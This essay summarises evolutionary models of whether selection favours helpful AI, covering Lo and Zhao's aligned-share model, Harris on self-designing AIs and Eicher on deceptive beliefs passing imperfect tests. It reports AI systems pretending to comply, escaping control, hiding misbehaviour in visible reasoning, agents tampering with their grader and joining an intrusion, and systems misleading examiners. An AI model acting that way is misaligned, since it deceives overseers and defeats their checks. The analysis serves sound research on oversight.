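Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, calculate how much AI systems would evolve to help people if people influenced which systems survived but didn't fully control them. In their model, an instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. A lineage is a group of instances with the same inherited policy. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, an instance either provides a service to people or spends all its resources on making more copies.

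The share of a lineage's instances that help people is its aligned share, f. The model has six other quantities:

- The cost, c, is the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by helping.
- The shock probability, p, is the chance in each cycle of a failure that hits every instance in a lineage, such as a fault in the weights they share.
- Targeting accuracy, s, is the chance that people support an instance that helped. They support an instance that didn't help with probability 1 − s. The difference between these chances is r = 2s − 1, which is 0 if people choose at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
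- The reward, B, is what a supported instance receives in a normal cycle, as a fraction of an unhelpful instance's earnings.
- Human restoration, h_H, is the number of instances that continue after a shock for each one that people choose to restore.
- Autonomous restoration, h_A, is the number that continue, per instance, without human help.

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because they depended on us. Lo and Zhao show that dependence alone doesn't favour kindness. Suppose helpful systems make people richer, and people then spend 30 per cent more on AI of every kind. A lineage that gives up a tenth of its resources to help grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, while one that gives nothing grows by a factor of 1.3. Both grow faster than before, but the helpful lineage loses ground just as quickly as it would have without the extra spending.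 Soil bacteria that help a plant would have the same problem if the plant fed all its nodules equally.

Helping can spread only if people give more to the systems that help. A helpful instance can expect a reward of sB in a normal cycle, and an unhelpful one (1 − s)B. The difference is rB, so helping pays for itself when

rB ≥ c

With c = 0.10 and s = 0.9, r is 0.8, so the reward must be at least 12.5 per cent of normal earnings for selection to favour lineages in which every instance helps.

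Lo and Zhao note the similarity to Hamilton's rule, with r in the role of relatedness. Unlike relatedness, r depends on human judgement, and people would have to keep inspecting AI systems to maintain it.

### Helping as insurance

Selection can favour some help even if people give no rewards in normal cycles (B = 0). Suppose people restore only helpful instances after a shock, and AI systems can't restore themselves. A lineage with no helpful instances then dies out at the first shock, while one in which every instance helps survives shocks well but grows slowly between them.

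A lineage in which some instances help people does better than one in which all or none do, because growth multiplies from cycle to cycle. Suppose there are 100 cycles, two of them with shocks, and helping reduces an instance's growth by 10 per cent in each normal cycle. A lineage in which a fifth of the instances help loses only 2 per cent of its growth in each normal cycle, and people restore a fifth of its instances after each shock. It ends up about 170 times as large as a lineage of the same starting size in which every instance helps, and 3.6 times as large as one in which a twentieth do.

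When B = 0 and s is above one half, the aligned share that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance. It comes from maximising average growth on a logarithmic scale. With perfect targeting and no autonomous restoration, this growth is a constant plus p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf), which is highest at f = p/c. The formula then subtracts for the unhelpful instances that people restore by mistake, and for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

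The table uses a shock probability of 0.02, or one shock in 50 cycles on average, and a cost of 0.10.

| Targeting accuracy | Autonomous restoration as a share of human restoration | Calculation | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Perfect | One tenth | 0.20 − 0.098 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 − 0.1225 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | One tenth | 0.20 − 0.1225 − 0.1225 | 0 |

Even without autonomous restoration, selection favours help only if people judge correctly more than about 85.5 per cent of the time. Once autonomous restoration reaches about a fifth of human capacity, selection doesn't favour help even if people judge perfectly. In the best case, four fifths of the instances still do nothing for people, which is much less care than Hinton's devoted mother would give.

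### How AI systems become less dependent

A lineage could use its resources to restore itself instead of helping people. In Lo and Zhao's model, each unit of resources used to help people produces rh_H/c units of human restoration, which is nine units with an accuracy of 0.95, a cost of 0.10 and h_H = 1. If a unit used for self-repair produces more than nine units of restoration, selection favours lineages that stop helping altogether. The change is sudden, so a modest improvement in self-repair could end a long period of helpful behaviour.

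Autonomy can also rise without such investment, because human capacity to restore AI systems may grow more slowly than the number of systems. In the worked example with perfect targeting and autonomous restoration at a tenth of human capacity, the aligned share is 0.10. If the number of instances doubles while total human capacity stays the same, autonomous restoration rises to a fifth of human capacity per instance, and the aligned share falls to 0.004. If AI systems can keep multiplying without human restoration, the share eventually reaches zero and stays there.

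### When people leave the checking to others

People may also stop checking which systems help them, because checking takes effort and money while everyone benefits from better-behaved AI, whether or not they check. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited human trait. If everyone shares the benefit equally, people who check have fewer descendants and the trait dies out. If checkers keep part of the benefit for themselves, the trait can spread, but only after enough people have it. In the worked example without autonomous restoration, more than 71 per cent of people would have to judge perfectly, with the rest choosing at random, before selection favoured any help.

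People don't inherit a habit of inspecting software, and human generations turn over far too slowly to matter here. But there is still a free-rider problem, because a company that pays for careful inspection competes with companies that don't. Governments could solve this by requiring all of them to pay, but the model doesn't include that option.

### Enough help for people to survive

Selection might favour some help but less than people need. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If those effects can grow without limit, and AI can outgrow humanity without being restored by people, human survival requires

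f > harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

where harm and benefit are the effects of one unit of each kind of activity. If they are equal, more than half of the instances have to help. With the best aligned share in the worked example, 0.20, people survive only if the harm is less than a quarter of the benefit.

AI systems that can't restore themselves can't drive people to extinction in this model. As human numbers fall, each shock destroys more AI systems, and the survivors do less harm. If AI systems can restore themselves, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, assuming that a larger human population could restore more systems. In 52 per cent, helping reached the level people needed within ten human generations. Early shocks improved people's chances by slowing the growth of AI while people became able to restore more systems.

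### Penalties and their removal

For now, people can also refuse to run or copy systems that misbehave. Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument relies on this power, and Lo and Zhao examine how well it would work when inspectors make mistakes. They compare four types of system: one that serves only itself, one that complies and loses 10 per cent of its growth by doing so, one that only appears to comply and loses 15 per cent, and one that escapes human control and loses 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge the first two types a tenth of the time.

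The table shows how fast each type grows compared with a self-directed system that nobody penalises.

| Growth lost as a penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears compliant | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliant systems win only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty doesn't deter selfishness, while a harsher one hurts wrongly penalised compliant systems so much that pretending becomes the better strategy. People who want strong penalties therefore need accurate inspection first.

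Some evidence suggests that AI systems do respond in these ways. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which strong pressure against misbehaviour in a model's visible reasoning led the model to hide the misbehaviour and continue it. They also cite a 2026 capability test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into live systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

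Good conduct that people establish through control can erode when control ends. Suppose helping reduces a system's reproduction by 5 per cent per cycle, and people then support AI systems at random. Over 50 cycles with few shocks, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). The decline can be much slower if people keep favouring helpful systems. In three such simulated cases, the average aligned share was still at least 0.87 during the first human generation, although selection was driving it towards 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. People who saw AI systems still behaving well decades after control ended could wrongly conclude that the behaviour was stable.

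### Fixed costs and inherited policies

Lo and Zhao keep the cost of helping the same in every cycle. But customers pay for much of the help that commercial systems give, so a lineage may lose nothing by giving it. A lineage is more likely to lose something when nobody pays for the help, as when a system protects a bystander or advises a lonely user to spend less time with it. The cost of helping could also change as systems become more capable. If it fell from 0.10 to 0.04, the best aligned share in the worked example would rise from 0.20 to 0.50, and if it rose to 0.20, the share would fall to 0.10.

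The model also assumes that each lineage inherits its policy from cycle to cycle. Real developers rewrite policies between versions and copy ideas from competitors, as Boudry and Friederich emphasise. A developer could therefore correct a decline within a single release, before selection had much effect. Training can also damage a disposition faster than selection would, as when helpfulness training damaged compassion in Seawell and colleagues' experiment.

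Another assumption is that instances of a lineage choose independently whether to help. Copies of one model may well behave alike, and a lineage whose instances all act together can't reduce its risk by mixing helpful and unhelpful ones. Under Lo and Zhao's formula for this case, with the worked example's values and no autonomous restoration, selection favours help from every instance if people judge correctly more than 99.4 per cent of the time, and help from none otherwise.

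Nobody has good estimates of how often a failure would destroy every unrestored instance in a lineage. The model also includes little detail about who does the restoring. A company would probably restore the systems that earn it the most money, so accuracy would depend on whether those systems also benefited people.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from illustrative ranges to see how much the values matter. Without rewards or autonomous restoration, selection favoured enough help for people in only 2.4 per cent of the combinations. A reward worth 20 per cent of normal earnings raised this to 36 per cent. These figures suggest that regular rewards for helpful systems would do more than the prospect of rescue after a rare failure, but they depend on the ranges chosen, so they aren't probabilities of survival.

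### AI systems that design their successors

When AI systems design their successors, people may control which systems get computing power but not what the successors are like. Kenneth Harris of University College London models this situation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Genetic mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible, but a redesigned AI may have little in common with its predecessor. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree on which no lineage returns to an earlier design.

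Long-run success on this tree depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean over time of the average fitness of a system's descendants in each generation. If the average alternates between 4 and 1, the geometric mean is 2, so the lineage does no better than one whose average stays at 2. A brilliant system can therefore lose to a modest one that designs better successors.

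Fitness can fall towards zero in this model. However, Harris proves that it approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy that keeps reproducing itself. Such copying could preserve care, but it would just as readily preserve any other trait that made a system fit.

Whether this benefits people depends on what they reward. Suppose one system has a capability of 8 and doesn't deceive anyone, while another has a capability of 7 but scores 10 because it misleads its examiners. If people allocate computing power by total score, the deceptive system gets more. Harris shows that when deception adds to fitness, selection favours both capability and deception. Even if fitter systems are usually more useful, a very fit one could still cause a catastrophe if there is no limit to the harm it can do.

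Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgement. This would make deceiving a human judge less useful, but it would select poorly for care, because success at such tasks doesn't show how well a system looks after people. His model also leaves out communication between AI systems and any ability to adapt their designs to how people behave.

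### Harmful beliefs that pass the test

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what happens when people select models using an imperfect test. Each model holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a true value (its real effect on the world) and an alignment signal (how good it looks to the testers). Models with better scores contribute more to the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it is harmful but looks good.

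No simulated model intends to deceive, so the results avoid the circularity that Boudry and Friederich object to. About 35 per cent of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive when a belief's appearance had no correlation with its true value, and none were when the two matched perfectly. The final share depended mostly on how well the test tracked true value, and selecting more strongly on the test made little difference.

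In a more complex version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. When the deceptive group supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, 32 per cent of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The increase is probably smaller than it looks, because some beliefs in the neutral group would also have been slightly harmful and looked good. Under strong selection, random changes to inherited beliefs raised test scores by 38 per cent but did not improve the models' true value.

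Eicher also tried to improve the testing. Used alone, adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value. Gradually making the evaluators better at recognising harmful beliefs reduced deception but also lowered test scores. Combining both measures with random changes to the beliefs produced a deceptive share about 9 percentage points lower than in the baseline and a higher true value, with no significant loss in test scores. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so some of them may be unnecessary. Harmful beliefs also do not directly affect a model's success in the simulation, whereas a real developer would probably withdraw a model that had caused a visible disaster.
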